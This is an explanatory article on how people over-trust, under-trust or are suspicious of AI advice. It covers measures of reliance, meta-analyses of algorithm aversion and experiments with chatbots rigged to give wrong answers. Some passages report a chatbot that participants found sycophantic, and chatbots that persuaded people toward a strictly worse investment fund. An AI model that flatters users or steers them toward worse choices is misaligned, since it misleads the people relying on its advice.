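# Over-trust and suspicion toward AI-generated content, and how each can be exploited

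## What it means to trust AI output the right amount

Trust in AI output is a person's belief that they can depend on what an AI system writes, says or recommends. When this belief is stronger or weaker than the system's accuracy warrants, people act on wrong answers or reject right ones. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in cockpits and control rooms. Later researchers extended the work to chatbots, machine-written text and synthetic speech, where other people may also have reasons to raise or lower someone's trust.

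In a 2023 court case, lawyers trusted AI output too much. They submitted a brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist, not knowing that a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, had made them up (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*).

People can also trust AI output too little, which is less noticeable than trusting it too much. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, and let them guess again. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some participants read that the estimate came from an algorithm, which had simply averaged 415 earlier guesses. On average, these participants moved only 45% of the way towards the estimate, even though an accurate final guess entered them in a raffle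 for $10. Their caution was understandable, because they had no way of knowing how accurate the estimate was. But whether someone over-trusts or under-trusts an output depends on its actual accuracy, not on what they could know about it, so these participants trusted the estimate too little.

### Misuse, disuse and calibration

The terms "misuse" and "disuse" come from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-relying on a machine and failing to monitor it properly, and disuse as neglecting a machine that would have helped. They blamed much disuse on false alarms, which they attributed to designers forgetting how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of the safe hours. The crew will hear about ten false alarms for each real one. If they learn to ignore the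 alarm, they will usually be right, but they will miss the real faults.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) links misuse and disuse of automation to how well people's trust matches its capability. In an example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In an example of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose, and distinguish it from reliance, which is what the person then does.

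Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the output is to be right. Over-trust means trusting or accepting output more than its accuracy warrants, and under-trust (Lee and See call it distrust) means doing so less. Lee and See also call for resolution and specificity. Resolution means that a large change in what the system can do produces a large change in trust. Specificity means that trust applies to a particular function at a particular moment. Someone who trusts a chatbot equally for spelling and for case law has low specificity, even if their average level of trust is reasonable.

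Averages can also mislead when a user's acceptance rate matches an AI system's accuracy. If the system is right 70% of the time and the user accepts 70% of its answers at random, the user makes the right call on only 58% of answers (0.7 × 0.7 for right answers accepted, plus 0.3 × 0.3 for wrong ones rejected). Accepting everything would have scored 70%. Accepting answers selectively helps only when people can tell good answers from bad ones. If they can't detect the errors, the best policy is to follow whichever is better on average, the person or the machine.

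Suspicion is doubt about content that arises because the reader knows or guesses that AI produced it, whatever its quality. It differs from under-trust because it concerns the reason for the doubt. A suspicious reader may correctly reject a false article without having noticed anything false in it. To isolate suspicion, an experimenter holds the content fixed and changes only what people believe about its source. Logg and colleagues did this by showing everyone the same estimate of 163 pounds and varying its stated source. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human advice over equally good machine advice, and algorithm appreciation is the reverse.

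### Measuring how far people follow advice

Most experiments on reliance use a procedure called the judge-advisor system. A participant answers, sees advice, and answers again. For numerical answers the usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A participant who first guessed 143 pounds, saw advice of 163 and settled on 152 moved 9 pounds out of a possible 20, so the advice had a weight of 0.45. A weight of 0 means that the advice changed nothing, and 1 means that the person adopted it outright. When the advice comes from one randomly chosen person, averaging it with one's own guess (a weight of 0.5) is generally the most accurate policy, but people typically give it only 0.30 to 0.35. Better advice deserves more weight, so an experimenter needs to know the quality of the advice before calling the movement too large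 or too small.

The same experiment can illustrate Cohen's d, the most common measure of the size of a difference between two groups. Participants who thought the advice came from other people gave it an average weight of 0.30, while those who thought it came from an algorithm gave it 0.45. Individuals varied widely around both averages, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 0.36. Dividing the gap of 0.15 by 0.36 gives a d of 0.42. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

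Many AI systems give a verdict rather than a number, for instance that a review is fake or a tumour is malignant. How often people agree with such a system is a poor measure of how much they rely on it, because some had already reached the same answer themselves. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) therefore also reports the switch fraction, the share of disagreements in which the user changes to the system's answer. This excludes coincidental agreement but doesn't show whether the user was right to switch.

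Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, split the count in two:

relative AI reliance = switches to right advice / all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right

relative self-reliance = refusals of wrong advice / all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What the person did |
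|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Switched, correctly (raises relative AI reliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Held out, wrongly (lowers relative AI reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Held out, correctly (raises relative self-reliance) |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Switched, wrongly (lowers relative self-reliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues measured relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance in 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI adviser judged half of them correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, while the other also saw the words that most influenced each verdict highlighted in the text. Highlighting raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9% and left relative self-reliance roughly unchanged, at 71.9% without highlighting and 69.5% with it.

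Researchers have not settled on these measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used the two relative measures, and ten followed an older scheme based only on the advice and the final answer. Under the older scheme, a person who agrees with correct advice counts as relying on it appropriately, even if they would have given that answer anyway.

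Asking people for a first answer can anchor them to it, and Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this helped keep switching low in their experiment. Outside the laboratory, people often ask a chatbot because they have not worked out an answer.

### Discernment and response bias

A reader can become harder to fool by learning to spot wrong answers or by rejecting more answers of every kind. The first improves discernment, which is the ability to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The second changes response bias, which is a general readiness to accept or reject answers whether or not they are right. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure of each.

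The theory assumes that every answer strikes the reader as more or less plausible, that right answers seem more plausible on average, and that the reader accepts whatever clears some private bar. Let H be the share of right outputs the reader accepts and F the share of wrong outputs the reader accepts. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(50%) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(84%) is about 1, and z(16%) is about −1. The value d′ (read "d prime") measures how much more plausible right answers seem to the reader than wrong ones, on average. When it is zero, the reader cannot tell them apart. The value c measures the reader's leaning toward accepting or rejecting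 answers, and is negative for a reader inclined to accept and positive for one inclined to reject. Cohen's d and d′ are both measured in standard deviations, but d compares two groups of people, while d′ compares right and wrong outputs as people judge them.

Suppose a reader accepts 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Since z(95%) is 1.64 and z(80%) is 0.84, d′ is about 0.80. After the reader sees a general warning that AI makes mistakes, acceptance falls to 70% for right answers and 39% for wrong ones. The reader now accepts about half as many wrong answers, but d′ is still about 0.80, because z(70%) is 0.52 and z(39%) is −0.28. The warning has made the reader more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. By contrast, a reader who accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones has a d′ of about 2.1, with a bar for acceptance nearly as high as the warned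 reader's.

| Reader | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | d′ | c | Correct decisions if half the answers are right | Correct decisions if 90% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 95% | 80% | 0.80 | −1.24 | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| After the warning | 70% | 39% | 0.80 | −0.12 | 65.5% | 69.1% |
| Discerning reader | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 | 85.0% | 89.0% |

The last two columns count accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one as correct decisions. A warning can improve these decisions without improving anyone's judgement. In this example, it helps readers if only half the AI system's answers are right, makes their decisions clearly worse if 90% are right, and breaks even at about 62%. The arithmetic treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which is hardly true of drug doses, where accepting a single wrong answer may do more harm than rejecting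 many right ones.

Simple subtraction gives a different result for this example. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from 15 percentage points to 31, which looks like a large gain in discernment. The two methods disagree because percentages bunch up near 100%, and the z-transform spreads them out again. That correction depends on the assumption that plausibility follows two bell curves of equal width, so a study that reports only one of the two figures is worth checking more closely.

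The distinction changes how to interpret the hotel-review results. Relative AI reliance is an acceptance rate for right advice, and 100% minus relative self-reliance is an acceptance rate for wrong advice, so both fit into the formula. Without highlighting, participants switched in 29.6% of cases when the AI was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. Schemmer and colleagues took this group's 71.9% self-reliance as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, but the participants were stubborn and showed almost no discernment. With highlighted words, d′ is about 0.23, still very low. Even that gain is uncertain, because the values are based on group averages and the rise in relative AI reliance was right at the usual threshold of statistical significance (p = 0.05).

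*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result for advice from an AI system that combines several kinds of input. Adding written explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper cautions against taking the overall gain as evidence that participants got better at telling right advice from wrong.

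A warning, an AI label (a visible statement that content was made by or with AI), an explanation or a training course improves judgement only if it raises discernment. If it changes c but not d′, people accept more or less of the output but are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A finding that a measure "reduces over-reliance" is incomplete unless the researchers also report how it affected people's acceptance of right answers.

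All of these formulas require outputs that are clearly right or wrong, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that chatbot outputs often are not. A long reply may be sound in one paragraph and false in the next. A chatbot's influence builds up over many turns, with no single moment when the user accepts it, and advice about a career or a marriage may have no correct answer. They suggest planting known errors in controlled studies, tracking whether users check what they read, and measuring how much of the chatbot's text users keep in their own writing. Planting errors comes closest to measuring d′, because researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong.

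### Why ratings cannot stand in for behaviour

Asking people how far they trust an AI system is much easier than setting up tasks and watching what they do, but their answers are a weak guide to their behaviour. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and that intention leads to behaviour, but many other things can interfere along the way. An operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on, or may be confident in their own ability and prefer to do the job by hand. People may also rely on advice from someone they distrust. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of someone who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available.

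*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants' ratings of their own reliance on an AI system correlated moderately with how often they followed its recommendations (r = 0.425). The ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour, leaving most of it unexplained.

Trust ratings are also a poor guide to whether people rely on AI appropriately. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who rated the AI as more trustworthy switched to right advice more often and resisted wrong advice less often. Higher ratings went with a general readiness to accept advice, which is response bias. But a high score on a trust questionnaire is not a measure of gullibility. Lee and See report an older result in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7%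 for people who scored low.

People's behaviour can also change while their trust ratings barely move. The highlighted words in the hotel reviews changed how often people took correct advice, yet average trust on a seven-point scale was 4.45 without them and 4.40 with them. Li, Yang and Lee (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, found a much wider gap between behaviour and ratings. Their participants guessed which city a photograph came from, with advice from an AI system that was always 70% accurate. The experimenters varied only the displayed confidence score, which on average was above, equal to or below the true accuracy.

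Among the 126 participants who received no feedback and no hint about the scores, those who saw inflated confidence switched to the AI's answer in 69.6% of disagreements, compared with 57.0% for accurate scores and 40.5% for deflated ones. After training and before the main tasks, participants also rated their trust in the system's overall ability. The three groups' average ratings were 5.22, 5.19 and 4.93 respectively, with no statistically significant difference. With 42 people in each group, the study could have missed a small real difference in trust. Even so, a questionnaire alone would not have shown the 29-percentage-point gap in how often people switched, or its effect on accuracy. Advice with accurate confidence scores improved participants' accuracy by 11.9 points, while advice with inflated or deflated scores improved it by only 7.2 and 6.5.

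## When people prefer AI advice and when they refuse it

In the weight-guessing experiment by Logg and colleagues, people moved their guesses further towards an estimate when they thought an algorithm had produced it. But Dietvorst and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it afterwards, even when it outperformed a human forecaster. In *Human Trust in AI* (2026), Irlenbusch reviewed economics experiments and concluded that neither aversion to AI nor appreciation of it is a general trait, and that whether people rely on AI depends on the setting.

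Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare AI with. Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with a group of other participants, so people who would have preferred an expert to both couldn't show it. When participants could choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm weakened. Professional forecasters also gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

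### Capability and personal treatment

Whether people prefer AI advice also depends on the task. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (Qin et al., 2025) predicts that people will prefer AI when it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to require treating someone as an individual. If either condition fails, they will prefer a human. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives the example of skin cancer. Patients often want a human doctor even when an AI system identifies the disease more accurately, because they feel that a doctor will understand their particular circumstances. This concern doesn't arise when AI forecasts a product's sales.

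To test this, Qin and colleagues pooled the results of 163 studies, with more than 80,000 participants in total, in a meta-analysis. Each study had compared people's preferences for AI and for humans in one context. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated how capable AI seemed in each context and how much the task needed personalisation. The researchers then sorted the results into four groups and averaged each one. The table shows Cohen's d from three of their robustness checks. A positive number means that people favoured AI.

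| Coders' ratings of the task | Split at the median rating | Eight outliers removed | Lower-quality studies removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High AI capability, low need for personal treatment | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| High AI capability, high need for personal treatment | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.39 |
| Low AI capability, high need for personal treatment | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.44 |
| Low AI capability, low need for personal treatment | −0.70 | −0.47 | −0.67 |

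Only the first row is positive, as the theory predicts, and it stays positive in all three checks. The theory is less accurate about the size of the effects. If low capability and a need for personal treatment each pushed people away from AI, the third row should be the most negative. Instead the fourth row is, although its tasks require little personal treatment.

The coders' ratings also can't show cause and effect. The coders were not the participants, and sales forecasts differ from medical diagnoses in many ways besides the two dimensions rated. Qin and colleagues did test one rival explanation, that people's preferences depend on how analytical or emotional a task is. When they substituted these measures for either or both of their own dimensions, the substitutes did not significantly predict a preference for AI.

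A fact-checking experiment shows that people can trust AI with some parts of a job and humans with others, depending on what they believe each can do. *Users trust AI and human fact-checkers equally, but for different reasons* (McVerry, 2026) describes the experiment, which was led by researchers at Penn State. They showed 291 US residents six headlines in simulated social media posts and told them that either an AI system or human fact-checkers had checked each post. Some participants saw the evidence that contradicted a post, others saw its suspicious wording flagged, and a third group got no explanation.

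Overall, participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers equally. But they tended to trust AI more for spotting red flags across large numbers of posts, and humans more for piecing together evidence. They assumed that machines were objective and accurate but lacked human judgement, and these beliefs cancelled out in the average. A researcher who had tested only one of these tasks might have reported appreciation of AI or aversion to it. S. Shyam Sundar, who co-wrote the study, thinks people underrate AI's ability to sift evidence from many sources. If he is right, their preference for humans on that task is under-trust.

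Investment professionals in *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion* similarly believed that AI could make good use of explicit knowledge, but they were less confident that it could use tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words.

### How large the aversion is

A second meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (d = −0.21). At this effect size, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time if one randomly chosen person rated an AI system and another rated its human counterpart.

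The average hides a great deal of variation. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.29 to −0.14, but that only describes how precisely the researchers know the average. The prediction interval describes where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall:

prediction interval = average ± 1.97 × √(variance of the true effects + squared standard error of the average)

With a variance of 0.249 and a standard error of 0.038, this gives −0.21 ± 0.99, or roughly −1.2 to 0.8. Collecting more studies would shrink the standard error but would not remove the variance, because the true effects differ between settings. If these effects follow a bell curve, people would favour AI in about a third of settings, so two researchers could find opposite results without either having made a mistake.

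Much of the aversion appears only when the human alternative is an expert. The average d was −0.27 in those comparisons and 0.01, or almost no preference, when the alternative was a non-expert. Experts were the comparison for 355 of the 440 effect sizes, so the overall average mostly describes how people compare AI with experts. People were also more negative about AI systems with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than about those with limited autonomy (−0.05).

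Preferring a human expert is reasonable if the expert is better, so the studies that presented AI and humans as performing equally well are a cleaner test of algorithm aversion. In those studies, people still leaned towards humans (d = −0.23). When the AI performed better, the average effect was −0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, whereas a group that cared only about accuracy would have favoured the AI. However, most of the effect sizes came with no information about relative performance.

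The two meta-analyses have conflicting results on robots. Zehnle and colleagues found the strongest aversion to them (−0.83), while Qin and colleagues found that people viewed tangible robots, such as those serving in restaurants, more favourably than intangible algorithms. The first result is based on only 13 effect sizes, which is too few to rely on.

Aversion has also weakened over time, from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later studies, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans (0.02) but still felt less positive about it (−0.17). The newest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about people who have since used much better chatbots for years.

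Zehnle and colleagues also conclude that aversion shrinks in more realistic studies and is partly an artefact of how researchers study it. The separate comparisons support this only weakly. The average effect was −0.16 when participants' choices had real consequences and −0.22 when they did not. It was −0.14 when researchers measured actual behaviour and −0.23 when they did not. Either difference could be due to chance. Aversion was slightly stronger in field settings (−0.25, against −0.21 elsewhere), though only 21 effect sizes came from the field.

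Other evidence suggests that people become more averse to AI advice when they have to act on it. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation of AI in studies of attitudes than in studies of behaviour. AMA's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises another meta-analysis, in which people preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to accept it, but showed no significant preference when they only evaluated the content. One possible reason for the conflict is that "behaviour" includes both choosing an adviser and changing an answer after receiving advice, and people may favour AI in one but not the other.

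### Preferring a human but following the AI

The psychologists Constanza Musso and Andreas Kappes ran three investment experiments with more than 1,250 people. The results appeared in *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, and Antipov (2026) describes them in *Ненавидите нейросети?* ("Do you hate neural networks?"). Participants first said whether they would rather have financial advice from a human or from AI, and most chose a human. They then made a provisional investment, received a recommendation from a human or from AI, and could change the amount, with real money depending on the outcome.

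Participants were randomly assigned a human or AI adviser, so people who disliked AI could not avoid it. In all three experiments, participants changed their investments about as much after AI advice as after human advice. In one experiment, people with less trust in AI were more likely to choose a human adviser, but they were no less receptive to the AI's recommendations.

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (2023), an earlier poster by the same researchers, gives more detail on two experiments with this design. The first had 138 participants and 32 rounds of investment, and the second had 578 and 26. In the first, the average weight on advice was 0.43. On a scale from 0 (strongly prefer an AI adviser) to 100 (strongly prefer a human), the average preference was 56.78, slightly toward a human.

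This makes the gap between preference and behaviour less surprising. A choice between two advisers shows which one a person favours, but not by how much. Someone who would give human advice a weight of 0.44 and AI advice 0.42 might pick the human every time and still follow both almost equally. Musso and Kappes also found that people's intention to take advice from a source predicted their behaviour better than their preference between sources did.

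In both early experiments, people who strongly preferred one kind of adviser gave its advice more weight. This is hard to reconcile with Antipov's statement that even opponents of AI follow its recommendations about as much as they follow people's. The safer conclusion is that a mild preference for humans, which most participants seem to have had, does little to stop someone from following AI advice.

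Musso and Kappes suggest that people may dislike AI for reasons that have little to do with how useful a particular piece of advice is. Irlenbusch similarly notes that resistance to AI can rest on principles such as human dignity rather than on a misjudgment of its accuracy. The investment experiments did not test how good the AI's advice was, so they cannot show whether participants followed it too much or too little.

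*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026) found the opposite mismatch in an experiment on charitable giving. Participants made a donation decision with real consequences after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They rated the chatbot as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human adviser, and also as more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to flatter and agree. The chatbot shared more facts and gave more reasons. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups. People may not take much advice from anyone about how generous to be, since the human advisers had no measurable effect either, so the result does not show that they discounted the AI in particular.

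### Following AI advice against the evidence

People can also be more willing to follow advice because it comes from an AI. In *Trust and reliance on AI*, Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) paid participants according to their results in an interactive task where the right course was uncertain. Merely knowing that advice came from an AI led participants to over-rely on it. They followed it even when it contradicted both the available information and their own assessment. This often produced inefficient outcomes for them and undesired effects on third parties.

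*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) offers one explanation for this kind of compliance. In several studies, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some thought they were talking to a chatbot and others to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. People who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They may have seen little point in objecting. In pilot studies, people said that AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its position was fixed in advance. These results are evidence of influence but not of over-trust, because there is no right answer about when to exercise.

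To show over-trust, a task needs a clearly wrong option. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people choosing it rose by over 20 percentage points. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share choosing the better one fell by almost 30 points, a clear case of over-trust.

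The chatbot did not become less influential when participants were told that a bank with an interest in the outcome had provided it. Human advisers with a financial incentive also steered people towards the fund they promoted, but were significantly less effective. Unlike Tomaino's studies, this comparison did not hold the messages constant, so the chatbot may have done better because its arguments were better, regardless of what people thought of AI.

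Attitudes to AI may still affect how well people judge its advice. Lancaster University's *Why relying on AI may lead to poor decision making* describes an experiment where people tried to tell real faces from synthetic ones with guidance from AI or from humans. People with more positive attitudes to AI did worse, but only when the guidance came from AI. This is compatible with the investment experiments, which measured only how far people moved in response to advice.

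### What people say in surveys

Survey questions are often about AI in general, so the answers reflect more than views on its accuracy. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports that 42% of people in a UK survey deliberately limit how much AI they use, largely because of privacy and security concerns. Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 UK adults for the study, according to Roar News' *The Imminent Burst*. Someone worried about privacy or security can still believe what a chatbot tells them.

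The Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's financial regulator, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. Investment Week's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or social media* (2026) reports that 56% said they trusted AI tools, compared with 47% for television and radio, 46% for the press and 29% for social media influencers. Yet 73% knew that AI can give inaccurate information. If both figures describe the same respondents, at least 29% trusted the tools while knowing they could be wrong, which is reasonable for people who check the answers but risky for others. Actuarial Post's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* adds that four in five of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing.

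## Why fluent and confident answers are believed

Most of the young investors in the Financial Conduct Authority's survey knew that AI can give inaccurate information. Knowing this doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong, because a language model's mistakes usually read just like its correct answers. Over-trust often begins when someone asks a chatbot a question that is hard or whose answer would take a long time to check. The reply arrives within seconds and is detailed, free of doubt and fluent (easy to understand, as text or voice). The reader can't judge the substance, so they judge the presentation, which is convincing. They accept the answer, and often feel surer of it than they would have felt about their own.

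How people talk about a subject is a fairly good guide to how much they know about it. Someone who talks easily about kidney disease in the right terms has probably studied it, since few people learn the terms without learning the medicine. Language models learn from text, so they write about as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right. Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* compares them to a doctor who has never encountered a body but has read millions of patient reports and learned how a diagnosis sounds. The comparison understates the ability of current models, whose medical answers are often correct, but it explains why readers can infer so little about an answer's accuracy from its fluency.

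*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants considered a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". People who mainly used the chatbot were also more confident, even when their accuracy was low.

### A chatbot secretly set to be right or wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do after they receive an answer. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known example, from the original 2005 test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If it cost 10 cents, the bat would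 cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

Participants could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions, chosen at random for each puzzle, made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, always with a short explanation.

The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory, 121 of whom had no chatbot. The other 238 opened the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they accepted 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In signal detection terms, d′ was about 0.6 and c was about −1.1, so participants were slightly able to tell right answers from wrong ones and strongly inclined to accept either.

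The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, though. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that people tend to think of by themselves, and Shaw and Nave didn't record participants' initial answers, so the figure includes cases where participants simply agreed with the chatbot by coincidence. Comparing accuracy with and without the chatbot avoids this problem. The table shows the share of puzzles that participants solved in the first and third experiments.

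| Participants | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no payment per answer or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, payment per right answer and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to a chatbot that was wrong lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. This average includes puzzles on which participants never opened the chatbot. If an unopened chatbot had no effect, the whole loss came from the 53% of puzzles on which they opened it, where accuracy fell by about 27 points. The same calculation gives a gain of about 46 points when the chatbot was right.

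Participants with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, rating their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 in the group without access. Their average accuracy was only about 5 points higher, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident than the rest. In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for a confidence rating after every puzzle, and the ratings were about the same whether the chatbot had been right or wrong.

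Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI system's answer without critically evaluating it. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone hands over part of a task but keeps thinking about it, as with a calculator. Across the three experiments, when participants opened the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7%, and rejected it but got the puzzle wrong 7.1%. Shaw and Nave count every case of following a wrong answer as surrender. But their data show what people answered, not how hard they thought, so following a wrong answer after reading the explanation carefully and finding it persuasive counts as surrender too.

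### Who resisted, and what payment and feedback changed

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a trust questionnaire had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer. (The odds are the chance of following divided by the chance of not following.) People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test had about a quarter of the odds. People who enjoy effortful thinking solved more puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, but this may be because they opened it less. Once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its mistakes.

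The result for trust is the most consistent of these. In the second experiment, trust again predicted whether people followed the chatbot, while intelligence and enjoyment of thinking did not. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so finding the chatbot convincing may have led some to report more trust.

The second experiment, with 485 participants, also tested whether people rely on AI more when they have less time to think. Some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, they solved 32.6% of puzzles, against 46.9% for people with no time limit. Yet they didn't open the chatbot more often (49.9% of puzzles, against 53.9%). Among people who used it at least twice, those with the time limit solved 71.3% of puzzles when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. The chatbot could therefore make up for the lack of time only when it was right.

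The third experiment had 450 online participants. About half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. These participants rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2%, compared with 87.6%). Their d′ was about 1.2, compared with about 0.3 in the other group, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious.

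They probably did so by working on the puzzles themselves. Their accuracy on a puzzle without the chatbot was 64.2%, about 22 points above the other group's. Because payment and feedback always came together, the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Even with both, people were still misled by wrong answers. When the chatbot was wrong, the paid group's accuracy was 19 points lower than without it, compared with 12 points for the unpaid group. A bad answer could lower the paid group's accuracy more because they could solve more puzzles alone. Both losses are rough estimates, since each participant attempted only one puzzle without the chatbot.

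### When deferring to the chatbot makes sense

The puzzles are designed to mislead, and the chatbot's mistakes matched those people were already inclined to make. A wrong answer that agrees with the reader's first thought gives them no reason to check it. People might reject other kinds of errors more easily. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the test captures a specific form of reasoning, and call for experiments on other tasks and outside the laboratory.

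The chatbot was also wrong on about half the puzzles, whereas current chatbots solve ones like these almost every time. Participants may have relied on habits that serve them well elsewhere, and most had little chance to notice over seven puzzles that this chatbot was less reliable. Shaw and Nave say that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

Their figures support this. If people solve 71.0% of puzzles when the chatbot is right and 31.5% when it is wrong, access to it helps on average as long as it is right more than about 36% of the time:

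71.0 × p + 31.5 × (1 − p) > 45.8, so p > 0.36

If the chatbot were right 95% of the time and the same people treated its answers in the same way, they would solve about 69% of the puzzles, compared with 45.8% without it. They would still accept most of its mistakes, but it would make few. However, they might check a better chatbot even less.

So the experiments are weak evidence that relying on chatbots leaves people worse off overall, but much stronger evidence that people often miss errors in particular answers, even errors they could have found with a minute's arithmetic.

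### What models know and what people think they know

Readers could choose which answers to trust if the wording showed how likely each one was to be right. A language model has some of this information, because it assigns a probability to each possible answer, and answers with higher probabilities are more often correct. But users normally see only the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

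In one study, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions that ranged from high-school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they generally overestimated how accurate the answers were.

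Steyvers and colleagues call one part of the problem the calibration gap. To measure it, they sorted the answers into groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (share of all answers in the group) × |average confidence − share right|

Calibration error is the average gap between how confident readers are in answers and how often those answers are right. If readers are 90% confident in half of the answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in the other half, of which 50% are right, their calibration error is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.10, or 0.20. Readers' actual error for GPT-3.5's answers was about 0.29, whether or not they considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic. The error was much lower for the probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers.

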